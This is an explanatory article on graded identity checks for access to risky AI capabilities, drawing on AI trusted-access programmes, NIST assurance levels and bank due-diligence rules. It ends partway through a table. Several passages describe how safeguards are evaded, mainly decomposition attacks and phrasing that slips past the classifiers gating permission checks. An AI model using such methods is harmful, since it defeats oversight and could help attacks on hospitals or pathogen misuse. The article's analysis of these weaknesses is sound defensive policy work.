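# Risk-proportionate identity verification for access to AI capabilities

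## Why AI providers grade their identity checks

Risk-proportionate identity verification means asking people for stronger proof of identity when what they want to use is more dangerous. Banks and government websites have worked this way for years, and AI providers took it up in earnest in 2026. AI providers grade their checks because some requests are impossible to judge from their wording. An ordinary chat account still requires only an email address. A provider may ask for a passport and a selfie for certain functions, and someone who wants a model's fullest help with hacking techniques or pathogen biology has to apply and wait for a review.

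### The same request from two senders

Suppose two users send an AI model the same code from a program that stores patient records. Both point out a flaw and ask whether an attacker could exploit it, and how. One user is a hospital's security team, which doesn't have enough people to fix every flaw at once and wants to know which are most urgent. The other opened an account ten minutes earlier with a throwaway email address, and may be a student or may be planning to lock the hospital's records and demand a ransom.

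OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the company's first scheme for vetted security workers. It uses almost the same example: a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from someone who wants to patch them or someone who wants to break in. In it, OpenAI admitted that restrictions against harm had "historically created friction for good-faith work".

Exploit-checking is a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves both protective or scientific work and serious harm. As *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) points out, US export rules use the term more narrowly, for goods with both commercial and military uses, while other writers apply it to anything that people can use for good or ill. The broader sense is the one that matters for access to AI, and it covers the hospital's question.

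The usual defence is a safeguard classifier, a system that detects risky requests or outputs and blocks, reroutes or logs them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the common designs. Some classifiers are small networks that read the model's internal activations, and others are separate language models that return a probability of harm. When the classifier detects misuse, the provider can end the chat, nudge the model towards refusing, or switch the conversation to a weaker model.

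A classifier that sees only the text gives identical messages identical scores, so no threshold can separate them. Suppose 1,000 accounts send the message about the flaw in one month, and ten of the senders mean harm. The provider can either refuse them all, which is over-refusal because 990 of them have honest reasons, or answer them all and help the ten. Neither a better classifier nor a model that is harder to trick will change this. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) likewise treats resistance to jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's refusals, as a separate problem, because whether a request of this kind is harmful depends on who sends it and why.

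A model can't tell the hospital's team from a ransomware gang by asking, because both can say they work for a hospital. An attacker can also avoid asking a suspicious question by splitting it into harmless-looking ones, a technique called a decomposition attack. In Wybitul's example, a model would refuse to explain how to modify a virus so that it escapes the immune system, but might well answer a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Account history helps a little, but new accounts have none. The provider needs some fact from outside the conversation that is hard to fake, and an identity check is one way to get it.

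### From a name to a permission

"Identity check" is a loose term for several separate steps. Digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supply most of the vocabulary. The steps are easiest to follow using one engineer on the hospital's team as an example.

Identity proofing happens when she enrols. She photographs her passport and takes a live selfie, and the provider establishes that the identity exists and belongs to her. NIST's *Glossary* divides proofing into validation, which confirms that the evidence is authentic and accurate, and verification, which confirms that the applicant is the person it describes. A thief using a stolen but genuine passport should pass validation and fail verification.

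Authentication happens each time the engineer signs in. She uses a password or a security key tied to her account to show that she is the person who enrolled. The holder of the anonymous account can do this just as well, because a security key is good evidence that the same person has come back, whoever that person is. NIST began grading proofing and sign-in separately in its 2017 revision, and NIST's *Change Log* gives strong pseudonymous sign-in as an example of why. Separate grades also matter when proofing is strong but sign-in is weak. If the engineer proves her identity with a passport and then protects the account with a password she uses everywhere, anyone who steals the password gets the access she was given for proving her identity.

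The hospital employs her and has told her to test its systems, and this matters more than her name in deciding whether she should have help with exploits. Facts about a person, such as age, nationality, employer or licence, are called attributes, and a provider can check them separately from the name. Authorization is the decision about what an authenticated user may do, and it usually depends on attributes.

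A provider might authorize a user for an access tier, a defined set of models and relaxed safeguards available after the user passes stated checks. A trusted-access programme gives vetted users capabilities that the provider withholds from the public. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs the *Cyber Verification Program*. Anyone may have code reviewed or known flaws patched without verification, but a user who wants to validate an exploit may need approval. Approval doesn't switch off the safeguards, and Anthropic forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier.

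None of these steps reveals what the engineer intends. A correctly identified employee with a grudge passes them all.

### Four purposes, four checks

A provider may want an identity check for four different purposes, and a check that works for one can be useless for another.

A ban does little if the banned user can return with a new email address. An attacker with many accounts can also spread a decomposition attack across them so that no single account's history looks suspicious. To limit how many accounts one person holds, the provider has to know whether a new user already has one, but it doesn't need the user's name. NIST uses the term "pseudonymous identifier" for a meaningless but unique code that lets a service link one person's visits without inferring anything else about them. If a trusted issuer gave each person exactly one such code, the provider could enforce the limit without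 identifying anyone.

Tracing misuse requires a name, or at least someone who can recover it later. If investigators find that the exploit used in a ransom attack on a hospital came from a chat, the provider can connect that chat to a person only if it kept both the identity-proofing record and the chat log. Trusted-access programmes therefore tend to set conditions on data. Anthropic generally requires users in its cyber programme to let it retain their data, with exemptions for some organizations. According to Wybitul, ordinary ID checks serve to leave an audit trail and deter abuse, and cost less than two dollars a person. The loss of privacy is harder to quantify. A file that ties real names to sensitive questions is a surveillance risk, as Wybitul concedes, and a target for thieves.

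To exclude barred people, a provider compares users' names with a list of terrorists, people under sanctions or its own banned users. It needs a reliable name and usually a date of birth, because many people share names. The comparison catches only people already on the list, so it doesn't stop a first-time criminal with a genuine passport.

A passport does little to show that someone is qualified. The provider needs evidence of the relevant attribute, preferably evidence it can confirm with the issuer. Anthropic accepts professional certifications from in-house teams that attack their own organization's systems with permission, alongside other proof that the team is real. Wybitul suggests biosafety certification for the riskiest questions about pathogens. Such requirements exclude many more people than an ID check does, including honest ones. If only some countries issue a certificate, researchers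 elsewhere cannot get access unless the provider offers them another route.

Suppose the owner of the anonymous account now uploads a valid passport. The provider can count this person, trace them and check them against a list, but it still doesn't know whether they have a legitimate reason to deal with the hospital's software.

### No more proof than the risk warrants

Under the proportionality principle, a provider should ask for no more proof of identity than the risk warrants. If it demanded every check from every user, it would collect passports even from people who want help with a cover letter, and it would lose users who have no passport or won't hand one over.

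In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that access to an AI system should narrow as its capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. They consider it a mistake either to give unrestricted access to every new capability or to lock down low-risk systems because of worries about the strongest ones. Their scheme allows anonymous use at the lowest tier, requires stricter checks as capability increases through the middle tiers, and limits the top tier to vetted organizations. They propose that public bodies administer the tiers, whereas each provider currently sets its own.

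Government practice is older and more exact. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, an agency first decides whether a service needs identity proofing at all, then matches the strength of the checks to the harm that could follow if they failed. It then assesses the harm the identity system itself may do, such as loss of privacy or legitimate users giving up because they cannot get through. NIST also lets an agency split a service so that its less sensitive functions need less assurance. An AI provider can likewise explain to anyone what a software vulnerability is but require proof of identity before helping to exploit one.

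NIST's method fits AI imperfectly, though, because it was designed mainly to stop impostors, who get into a service by posing as someone else. An AI provider has to worry as much about a correctly identified account holder who asks for something seriously harmful. Stronger proofing makes that person easier to find afterwards and perhaps more hesitant, but they can still do harm.

Proportionality also depends on what users could do before the provider introduced the check. Wybitul argues that if a provider already refuses a request from everyone, offering verification leaves honest users no worse off, because they can either accept the refusal as before or prove who they are and get an answer. This assumes that the check is strict enough to stop nearly all attackers. If the provider currently answers everyone, a new check burdens people who had faced none, and the provider needs a better reason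 for it.

### How graded checks reached AI

In finance, the practice is called know your customer (KYC), the duty to identify customers and understand what they use a service for. Banks carry it out through customer due diligence, a set of checks that grow stricter with the customer's risk. Similar checks are voluntary for sellers of made-to-order DNA. US guidance recommends that they screen the order and confirm that the buyer is a legitimate member of the scientific community.

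Little of this had reached AI by July 2024. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggested that a user might have to authenticate as, for example, a certified cybersecurity expert before using certain capabilities, and called such proposals "currently hypothetical".

Two proposals from the spring of 2025 explicitly included KYC. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, discusses it in one paragraph. Under its proposal, a virologist with a legitimate need would get access to dual-use capabilities after verification. Safeguards would stay on for new anonymous accounts but could be removed for enterprise customers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the checks to deter some attackers and make bans more effective, since anyone banned for trying to bypass the safeguards would have to get past the identity check again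 to return. The enterprise exemption looks like the weak part, because a corporate contract is evidence only that someone pays the bills, which a front company can also do. They seem aware of the difficulty, since a table in the paper lists validating KYC information among the "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and not solved by technical fixes alone.

Shah and colleagues developed the idea in much more detail a month later. An applicant would submit a statement of intended use for review, much as many universities require researchers to submit plans for dual-use experiments. The provider would then monitor whether the applicant's queries matched the statement, and watch for the warning signs that banks use, such as a sudden jump in activity or a change in who owns the account. It would also vet the applicant, which could mean asking for government ID, searching terrorist lists and press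 reports, and checking past queries for a record of safe use. Shah and colleagues offer as a model the closer checks that banks make on riskier customers, such as finding out who ultimately owns a company.

It also offers a lesson from finance about evasion. US banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split large sums into smaller ones, and the law later made the splitting itself a crime. A decomposition attack works in much the same way, splitting a request into smaller questions. An AI provider can't make this a crime, but it can close the account, which hurts only a user who can't easily open another.

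A provider could run two models, one without the dangerous capability, and open the complete one only to people who have passed review. Or it could give everyone the complete model and check permissions only when a conversation reaches the dual-use capability. Most users would never notice the permission check, and Shah and colleagues add that a simple jailbreak would not get past it. But a classifier or something similar must first recognize that the conversation has reached a dual-use capability, and an attacker whose phrasing evades detection never faces the permission check. Using two separate models avoids this weakness if developers can remove a capability cleanly, but the paper reports an ongoing dispute over whether existing methods do. Neither proposal included a trial, so in 2025 the case for KYC in AI rested on analogy and argument.

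Working programmes followed within a year. OpenAI opened its cybersecurity pilot in February 2026, and in April its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced the pilot's expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company now argued that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. The emphasis did shift, but OpenAI kept its safeguards on the general models. Anthropic confirmed the same month that some functions of Claude would require government ID, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'*.

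By late 2026 both companies ran tiered schemes for security work, and providers had begun to treat advanced biology similarly. The hospital's team can now apply for Anthropic's lowest cyber tier, which covers checking whether a flaw is real. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The owner of the anonymous account can also apply, as an individual researcher, but will have to provide a photo ID and perhaps a live selfie.

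## How the NIST guidelines define and select assurance levels

How much a photo ID and a selfie establish depends on how someone checks them. NIST defines assurance levels for these checks in Special Publication 800-63, whose current edition, Revision 4 (SP 800-63-4), was released in July 2025. US federal agencies have to follow it. According to NIST's *Introduction*, companies may use it where they see fit, so it doesn't require an AI provider that asks for a passport to meet any particular level.

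The provider can check documents itself or hire an identity service, which NIST calls a credential service provider. There is a market in certifying these services. Biometric Update's *Kantara publishes Service Assessment Criteria for Identity Assurance Framework* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry body that assesses them, has aligned its criteria with the new rules on proofing.

### How proofing works, step by step

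Suppose the hospital's engineer applies for help with exploits, and the AI provider sends her to an identity service. The proofing volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the service should verify who she is.

The service first collects evidence and enough facts to distinguish the applicant from everyone else it serves. Each service decides which facts it requires, called core attributes, but they must include a government identifier, such as a passport, driver's licence or Social Security number. They should also include her full name, date of birth and an address, which can be a phone number or email address. If her documents lack one of these, she can supply it herself.

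The service then validates the evidence, which means checking whether the document is genuine. A trained person can inspect it in hand or on a screen, or software can scan it for security features such as holograms. If the document holds digital data, software can check the issuer's digital signature on that data.

The service validates the attributes separately, because a convincing forgery may carry invented details and a genuine card may be out of date. It compares the engineer's details with an authoritative source, meaning the issuer or someone with direct access to the issuer's records. A state motor vehicle department, for example, is an authoritative source for driver's licences. The service may also use a "credible" source, which is regulated and either has data the service can trace to an issuer or cross-checks data from several places. The service must also check death records,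 which helps catch people using a dead person's details.

The service has now established that the engineer exists and that her passport is real. It still has to verify that the passport is hers, usually by comparing her face with the portrait. For other kinds of evidence, she might return a code, sign in to an account, or report the amount of a tiny deposit in her bank account. Temoshok and colleagues forbid verification through personal questions, such as where she used to live, at every level, although a service may use such questions as an extra fraud check.

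After an applicant passes the identity check, the service sends a notice to an address it has validated, explaining how the recipient can object if they never applied. This notice may be how a victim of identity theft finds out.

### FAIR, STRONG and SUPERIOR evidence

NIST sorts identity evidence into three strengths based on how carefully the issuer checked the person's identity, how well someone else can validate the evidence, and whether it includes a way to verify its owner.

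FAIR evidence comes from an issuer that follows formal procedures to confirm identity. It shows the person's name and has security features that make it hard to copy. Student and company ID cards can qualify, as can bank and phone accounts. Banks have a legal duty to identify their customers, so holding a bank account is some evidence of who a person is.

STRONG evidence must carry a portrait or other biometric, and its issuer must follow written procedures under regular outside oversight. The usual example is a physical driver's licence.

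SUPERIOR evidence also contains data that the issuer has digitally signed. A skilled forger can imitate a printed page, but changing even one letter of the signed data makes the signature fail. The issuer must also have enrolled the person in an attended session. Temoshok and colleagues list US passports, other countries' e-passports, mobile driver's licences, Japan's My Number card and the personal identification data in the European Digital Identity Wallet as SUPERIOR evidence.

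Under NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, a service must validate SUPERIOR evidence cryptographically and trace the signature back to a trusted issuer. A service that can't do this may treat the document as STRONG if the document passes one of the ordinary inspections. The same passport can therefore count as SUPERIOR with one identity service and STRONG with another.

### What each level requires

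An organization can decide that it doesn't need identity proofing. If it does need it, there are three identity assurance levels (IALs). IAL1 should limit attacks that are easy to repeat on a large scale, such as automated sign-ups and invented identities. IAL2 adds protection against targeted attacks, basic forgery and stolen documents. IAL3 adds protection against more sophisticated versions of these.

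| Level | Evidence required | Ways to verify ownership | Remote or on-site |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proofing | None | None | Either |
| IAL1 | One piece: STRONG, SUPERIOR, or FAIR that allows digital validation or carries a portrait or other biometric | Returning a code or the amount of a small payment; signing in to a linked account; face comparison by a person or software | Either, with or without an agent |
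| IAL2 | One FAIR and one STRONG, or two STRONG, or one SUPERIOR | Non-biometric, biometric or digital evidence pathway | Either, with or without an agent |
| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | Face comparison by a person or software; comparison of another stored biometric; unlocking a device or app and comparing the portrait it holds | On-site only, with an agent in the room or on video at a controlled kiosk |

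In a remote check at IAL2, the service has to verify that the applicant owns every piece of evidence. The guidelines give three pathways for doing this, and a service may combine them.

The biometric pathway uses software to compare the applicant with a portrait or another stored characteristic, such as a fingerprint.

The non-biometric pathway allows a face check if a trained person makes the comparison, either live or later from a recording. Alternatively, the service can post a code to an address taken from the document and confirmed with an authoritative source. NIST considers posted codes a reasonable deterrent to high-volume fraud, since each one takes the attacker time, but warns that relatives can intercept them. For FAIR evidence, a code sent to a confirmed phone number is enough.

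In the digital evidence pathway, applicants show that they control an account or credential. Someone with a bank account can sign in to it or report the amount of a small deposit made to it. Someone with a digital wallet can unlock it and present signed data. An e-passport can't be used this way because its owner has no way to unlock the chip, so the owner needs one of the face checks or a posted code.

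IAL3 requires no more documents than IAL2, but it requires an attended session at a place or on a device that the service controls. The service also takes a biometric sample and keeps it. If the applicant later denies having enrolled, or loses access to the account, the service can compare the person with the sample.

NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* also sets minimum accuracy for the tools. Face-matching software may wrongly match no more than one pair in 10,000 and wrongly reject no more than one in 100. The standard for document scanners is much looser, and allows them to accept up to a tenth of fraudulent documents and reject up to a tenth of genuine ones. NIST also warns that every kind of remote proofing is vulnerable in some way to forged images and video, even with the required defences.

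### Why there are three scales

Until 2017, NIST graded a whole system with a single number, its level of assurance. The number covered both how well an agency knew who had enrolled and how well it protected the sign-in, so there was no good way to grade a system that protected the sign-in well but let users stay pseudonymous.

The 2017 revision replaced the single number with three. NIST's announcement, *Mic Drop*, summed up the change as "Goodbye LOA…Hello IAL, AAL, and FAL". IAL grades proofing, the authentication assurance level (AAL) grades sign-in, and the federation assurance level (FAL) grades how safely one organization passes the results to another. For example, an identity service might tell an AI provider that the engineer has signed in and that it proofed her to IAL2. In a bulletin that August, NIST (2017) said separate grades would fit market-driven business models better and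 give organizations more flexibility.

For sign-in, AAL1 allows a single factor, such as a password. AAL2 requires two, and AAL3 requires a phishing-resistant cryptographic key that nobody can copy off the device. An organization can choose the sign-in level separately from the identity-proofing level (IAL). The base volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) gives the example of a service that needs only IAL1 because a proofing failure would do little harm, but needs AAL2 because users can see personal information after signing in.

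IAL1 has changed meaning, which can mislead anyone reading older documents. SecureIDNews' *Level of Assurance changes for digital Identity get real in new NIST* says that in the draft of the 2017 edition, IAL1 meant that users only stated who they were. The 2025 revision made IAL1 a new level with real checks and uses "no proofing" for cases where users just give a name. A company that claims IAL1 under the old rules may therefore have checked nothing.

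The European Union still uses one combined scale. Its eIDAS regulation of 2014 grades electronic identity schemes, such as national ID cards that work online, as low, substantial or high. A low scheme should reduce the risk that someone misuses an identity, a substantial one should reduce it substantially, and a high one should prevent it. A scheme has to meet a level's requirements for enrolment, the credential and sign-in to claim that level, so the EU levels don't correspond exactly to IALs. If a scheme enrolled people in person but let them sign in with only a password, NIST could record strong proofing and weak sign-in separately, while the weak sign-in would limit the EU grade. The EU's grades help member states decide when to accept one another's schemes, while NIST's levels help an organization decide what to ask of its own users.

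### How an organization chooses a level

An AI provider could try to follow NIST's five-step process. The provider would first describe the service, the groups who use it and everyone a failure could affect, and NIST insists that this include people who never use the service. If an intruder got into a power plant's controls, the victims would be the people living nearby. For a model that helps to test exploits, the victims could be a hospital's patients.

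Next, the provider asks what would happen if an intruder got in as a member of each group. It has to consider at least five categories of impact:

- disruption of the organization's work
- loss of trust or reputation
- information reaching people who shouldn't see it
- financial losses, including legal liability
- deaths, or threats to people's safety, their health or the environment

The provider rates the impact in each category as low (a limited effect), moderate (a serious effect) or high (a severe or catastrophic effect). In the safety category, an injury that needs only minor medical attention is low and a death is high. The provider then combines the ratings into a single rating for each group of users. If the group needs identity proofing, a low rating leads to IAL1, moderate to IAL2 and high to IAL3. The sign-in levels follow the same pattern.

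The way the provider combines the ratings can change the required assurance level. Suppose an intruder among the exploit testers would have a low impact in four categories and a high impact on safety. If the provider takes the highest rating, the group is high-impact and every tester must attend an IAL3 session. If it scores low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, and weights the categories equally, the average is 1.4, which is closest to low, so IAL1 is enough. NIST allows both methods as long as the organization documents its choice and applies it to all its services. Two careful providers could therefore assess the same danger identically but require very different proof of identity. For a capability that could kill people, taking the highest rating seems safer, because averaging lets low ratings in other categories offset a high rating on safety.

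The fourth step, tailoring, adjusts the initial level. The provider has to assess how the checks would affect privacy, whether they would keep legitimate users out, and whether they would stop the attackers it faces. It can then raise or lower the level, or swap one safeguard for another. In NIST's example, an agency whose users often lack good documents accepts weaker evidence for a payment service and reviews the transactions more strictly. An AI provider could likewise accept weaker evidence from some researchers and monitor their accounts more closely. It would have to record its reasons and any remaining risk in a Digital Identity Acceptance Statement.

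NIST requires the assessments but doesn't require an organization to change anything as a result. An organization could find that its checks exclude many honest people and still keep the level it started with, as long as it documents the decision.

The fifth step is to keep measuring how the system performs. NIST recommends tracking how many people fail, how many give up partway, how long proofing takes and how much fraud gets through. It also suggests an adjusted failure rate that leaves out suspected fraudsters. Without that adjustment, a provider can't tell whether a check is blocking fraud or blocking legitimate applicants, such as people with old phones.

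### People whom the check shuts out

An organization must start considering which users it might exclude before it chooses an assurance level. In the first step, it must estimate how many people in each group have the documents it might ask for. During tailoring, it must make sure that users can complete verification whatever their abilities, resources, access to technology or economic status. NIST gives the example of people without affordable high-speed internet, who can't complete a remote check. An organization could offer them appointments at a post office or community center, or visit them at home.

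For applicants who will never have the right documents, NIST recommends trusted referees, trained staff who can make judgments about unusual circumstances. A referee might accept proof of a recent name change when the applicant's passport and bank records show different names. NIST also recommends letting other people vouch for an applicant who lacks evidence, if the risk allows. Anyone who vouches has to pass proofing at the same level or higher, which prevents a chain of unverified people from vouching for one another.

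The guidelines recommend these two routes, but they require a complaints process that applicants can easily find and human staff who can overrule automated decisions. They also require that face-matching software perform no more than 25 percent worse for any demographic group than for users overall. For example, if it wrongly rejects 0.6 percent of all users, it may wrongly reject at most 0.75 percent of any group.

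NIST wrote these rules with public services in mind, where a wrongly rejected person may lose a benefit they are entitled to. An AI company has more freedom to turn customers away. But if it blocks a capability for everyone who fails an identity check, a security researcher without a passport is in much the same position as a benefits claimant without one, and a referee would help both.

### Which level does a passport and selfie reach?

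Suppose the engineer photographs her passport, takes a live selfie and submits nothing else. The answer here is an inference from NIST's rules, not a NIST ruling.

Her passport is listed as SUPERIOR evidence, and one SUPERIOR piece is enough for IAL2. But a photograph of the printed page has no digital signature for the identity service to check, so the passport counts as STRONG at best. IAL2 requires a second piece of evidence alongside a single STRONG one, so her application fails at that level however well her selfie matches the portrait. It can still reach IAL1, which accepts one STRONG piece and allows a face comparison to verify ownership.

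Now suppose she holds the passport against her phone, the app reads the chip, and the service verifies the signature back to the issuing country. The passport now counts as SUPERIOR and meets IAL2's evidence rule by itself. The signature also confirms the name, date of birth and passport number, so the service doesn't have to look these up elsewhere. The selfie completes the biometric pathway if software compares it with the portrait, or the non-biometric pathway if a trained person does. The combination can reach IAL2 but not IAL3, because she did everything remotely on her own phone.

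Both results assume that the service meets the other requirements. It must capture the passport live, since an uploaded image could be an edited copy, and test whether the selfie shows a living person. In the photograph-only case, it must also check her details against an outside source. It also needs an address for the notice of proofing, which can be a validated email address at IAL1 but must be a postal address or phone number at IAL2. So even with the chip, a service that collected only the passport and selfie would fall slightly short of IAL2.

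If the engineer's phone can't read the chip, she can still reach IAL2 by adding evidence. A driver's licence or a second passport would give her a second STRONG piece. A phone account counts as FAIR if the service confirms it with the carrier and she returns a code sent to the number. NIST recommends letting people move up this way without repeating checks they have already passed. An AI provider could therefore accept a photographed passport for one tier and ask for one more piece of evidence when the user applies for the next.

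A provider's request for "government ID and a selfie" doesn't by itself determine the assurance level. A photographed driver's licence reaches only IAL1, and most physical licences lack the signed data that could raise them to SUPERIOR.

### Why email, phone and card checks fall short

An email check shows that someone can open an inbox. Anyone can create an address under any name, so the address isn't evidence of identity in NIST's sense, and returning a code sent to it doesn't verify who owns a document. The address is still useful for contacting the person.

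A phone check is closer to identity proofing, because a phone account can be FAIR evidence. If the carrier confirmed the account holder's details, the user returned a code, and the service validated a government identifier, the process could reach IAL1. The usual text-message check only asks the user to return a code, which shows that they control the number. That number may belong to a prepaid SIM that nobody registered under a real name.

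Payment cards have the same problem. The bank that issued a card has probably identified its customer, and Temoshok and colleagues accept a bank account as FAIR evidence when the applicant signs in to it or reports the amount of a small deposit made to it. An ordinary card payment involves neither step. It shows that the user has working card details, which could be stolen or come from a gift card, and the AI provider doesn't learn whom the bank identified.

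Combining all three checks doesn't help much either. A user with a confirmed email address, a working phone number and a paid subscription has still not given a government identifier, which IAL1 requires the service to validate. Under NIST's current terms, this user has had no identity proofing. The checks may still serve a different purpose by making it more expensive to open hundreds of accounts.

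### Harm from the right person

NIST's definition of risk focuses on impostors. For proofing, NIST counts the harm expected if an impostor uses a legitimate user's identity to get into a service or receive a credential.

Suppose that, of the ten malicious senders among the 1,000 accounts that asked about the hospital's software, four use stolen identities and six use their own. Flawless proofing would stop the four, but the other six would pass because they are who they say they are. NIST's impact assessment counts the harm from the four but not the harm from the six, since no identity check has failed for them. If all ten used their own names, the assessment would find no impact, however much damage they did.

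If the guidelines are read literally, the process might end before a level is chosen, because NIST doesn't require proofing when a service needs no personal information to carry out a transaction, and a model can explain an exploit without the user's name. The descriptions of typical users at each level also tie risk to what users can reach inside the service. At IAL2 they can change bank details or see other people's data, and at IAL3 they may administer servers or open many highly sensitive records. An AI user, however, can do the damage elsewhere with information from the model.

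Temoshok and colleagues also include accountability for high-risk actions among the reasons to proof someone's identity. In their example, changing how fast a dam releases water, the operator may be exactly who they claim to be, and proofing establishes whom to hold responsible. An AI provider could make the same case for proofing users who request exploits. But the impact ratings provide no way to weigh that accountability, and the guidelines explicitly exclude deciding whether a person is suitable for a service.

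The proofing rules cover individuals, not organizations, so they can't establish whether a company applying for access to an AI model is genuine. The guidelines also don't explicitly address programs that use a service on someone's behalf, though many businesses use AI models this way.

An AI provider can use an IAL to describe how rigorously it has verified a person's identity. It needs another method to decide which capabilities should require that verification and what else to find out about the person. Banks have had to develop such a method because a money launderer can open an account with a genuine passport.

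## How banks match customer checks to risk

After verifying a customer's identity, a bank still has to watch for money laundering. Most of the rules for doing so start with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It adopted its current Recommendations in 2012 and last updated them in June 2026. FATF (2012) accepts that countries with different legal and financial systems can't all take identical measures, so each country writes the standards into its own law. FATF assesses countries and publishes lists of those with serious weaknesses, but it can't fine banks.

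FATF's Recommendations rest on a risk-based approach, under which countries and banks work out where the risk of money laundering is high or low and put their effort where it is high.

### What a bank has to know about an ordinary customer

Suppose a woman opens a bank account for her small catering company. Under Recommendation 10, which covers standard due diligence, the bank has to identify her and the company and verify both against reliable, independent documents or data. It also has to find out who ultimately owns the company and understand what the account is for, which might be card payments from customers and monthly transfers to suppliers. While the account is open, the bank compares the money passing through it with that description.

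NIST's identity proofing covers only the first of these tasks. The others are aimed at people who use their real names. If the caterer's account starts receiving large transfers from abroad and forwarding the money the same day, its activity no longer fits a catering business, even though her passport is still genuine.

Banks must run these checks when they take on a customer, and for one-off transactions above 15,000 dollars or euros. They must also run them whenever they suspect money laundering or doubt what a customer told them earlier. A bank that can't complete the checks must turn the customer away or end the relationship, and consider reporting the case to the authorities.

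### Lighter and heavier checks

Banks may use simplified due diligence for customers and products that a risk assessment has found to be lower-risk. The bank still identifies the customer, but it may verify the identity later, once transactions pass a set amount. It may also update its records less often, monitor the account less closely, and infer the account's purpose from its type instead of asking. FATF's examples of lower-risk products include pension schemes and accounts with limited functions for people who have never had a bank account. The bank may not use simplified checks, however small the account, if it suspects money laundering.

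Banks apply enhanced due diligence where the risk is higher. The warning signs may concern the customer (a company with a needlessly complicated ownership structure), the country (one under sanctions or known for corruption) or the product (private banking for the wealthy). The bank then asks where the money came from, gets a senior manager's approval and watches the account more closely. Some relationships call for extra checks by their nature. Persona (2023), which sells identity checks, lists politically exposed persons, such as ministers and their families, and correspondent banking, in which one bank handles payments for another bank's customers.

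A bank can also time a check to when the risk arises. A life insurer, for example, may not know for decades who will receive the money. According to CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, a text from FATF's Caribbean affiliate, the insurer should in certain cases verify the beneficiary's identity at payout. If the beneficiary is a company that presents a higher risk, the insurer also has to look into who owns or controls it.

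### Owners behind companies, and checks by other firms

The beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a customer. Suppose a man owns 80 percent of a holding company, which owns 40 percent of a firm that wants an account. His indirect share of the firm is 32 percent. Many countries set the threshold for identifying owners at 25 percent, a figure FATF gives as an example. A bank in one of those countries would have to identify him, even though his name is not on the firm's share register.

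Owners can easily stay below the threshold, for example by splitting a firm among five relatives with 20 percent each. FATF therefore tells banks to look next for anyone who controls the firm by other means, such as a side agreement, and to identify the senior manager if they find nobody. Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal to remove AI safeguards for enterprise customers included no such step, which a front company could exploit.

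Recommendation 17 lets a bank rely on another firm's checks of a customer's identity, ownership and purpose. The other firm must be supervised for these duties. The bank must get the information immediately and be able to get copies of the documents without delay. It remains responsible for any mistakes the other firm makes. It can't rely on the other firm for monitoring, because only the bank sees what happens in its own accounts.

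Monitoring often leads a bank to report a suspicion to a national financial intelligence unit, which combines reports from many institutions. The bank must not warn the customer. The law protects a bank that reports in good faith, even if its suspicion is wrong. Mexico's rules for banks, compiled by Gobierno de México (2022), require reports on dealings with customers that may involve money laundering or terrorist financing, and on similar conduct by a bank's own directors and employees.

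### What FATF changed in 2025

FATF had permitted simplified checks for years, but many countries and banks made little use of them. The old text of FATF's first Recommendation, preserved in CFATF's *Recommendation 1*, said that countries that identify lower risks "may decide to allow simplified measures", so a cautious regulator could comply without allowing any.

In February 2025, FATF revised its standards to require countries to allow and encourage simplified measures where risk is lower. FATF (2025) also replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate" throughout the standards, and defined a proportionate measure as one that corresponds to the level of risk and effectively mitigates it. Under that definition, a check is disproportionate if it is too heavy for the risk or too weak to reduce it.

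Two other amendments address practices that had kept checks burdensome. Supervisors must now consider what a bank has already done to reduce its risks, because a supervisor who looks only at the risks will push the bank to over-comply. FATF also no longer lists remote customers as an example of potentially higher risk if the bank has suitable safeguards, since opening accounts online is now normal in many countries.

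Banks themselves got a weaker duty, which is to consider varying their checks with the type and level of risk. A bank can consider this and change nothing, as an agency can under NIST's process. Permission to vary checks also has conditions. In the version of *Revisions to Recommendation 1* that the British Virgin Islands' financial regulator gave to firms (BVI FSC, 2025), products for financial inclusion must still mitigate the risks that an assessment identifies.

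In June 2025 FATF published non-binding guidance on financial inclusion that explains the changes. According to CGAP, a research group that works on access to finance, FATF used the guidance to remind its own assessors of positions it has held for some time. Assessors rate each country, and a regulator who fears a poor rating has little reason to let banks simplify customer checks. The guidance also treats financial inclusion as a way to fight crime, since people without accounts use cash and informal lenders that nobody monitors. CGAP says this idea was new when the Dutch presidency of FATF adopted it in 2009.

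### Mexico's account levels

In August 2011, for example, Mexico's finance ministry adjusted its anti-laundering rules to simplify customer checks for a new range of low-risk accounts. The central bank and the banking regulator had already created the accounts, which needed simpler identification to serve their purpose, according to the copy of the resolution kept by the Supremo Tribunal de Justicia de Sonora (2011).

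The caps are set in UDIs, units of account that rise with inflation. In June 2026 the central bank announced an extra level for small shops, Level 2 Bis. The Secretaría de Finanzas de Guanajuato (2026), a state finance ministry, put that level's cap at 132,000 pesos a month. The peso figures here use the rate implied by that figure, about 8.8 pesos per UDI.

| Level | What the customer provides | Cap in UDIs | Cap in pesos, mid-2026 |
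|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The least of any level | Deposits of 750 a month and a balance of 1,000 | 6,600 a month and a balance of 8,800 |
| 2 | Basic details and documents such as proof of address | Deposits of 3,000 a month | 26,400 a month |
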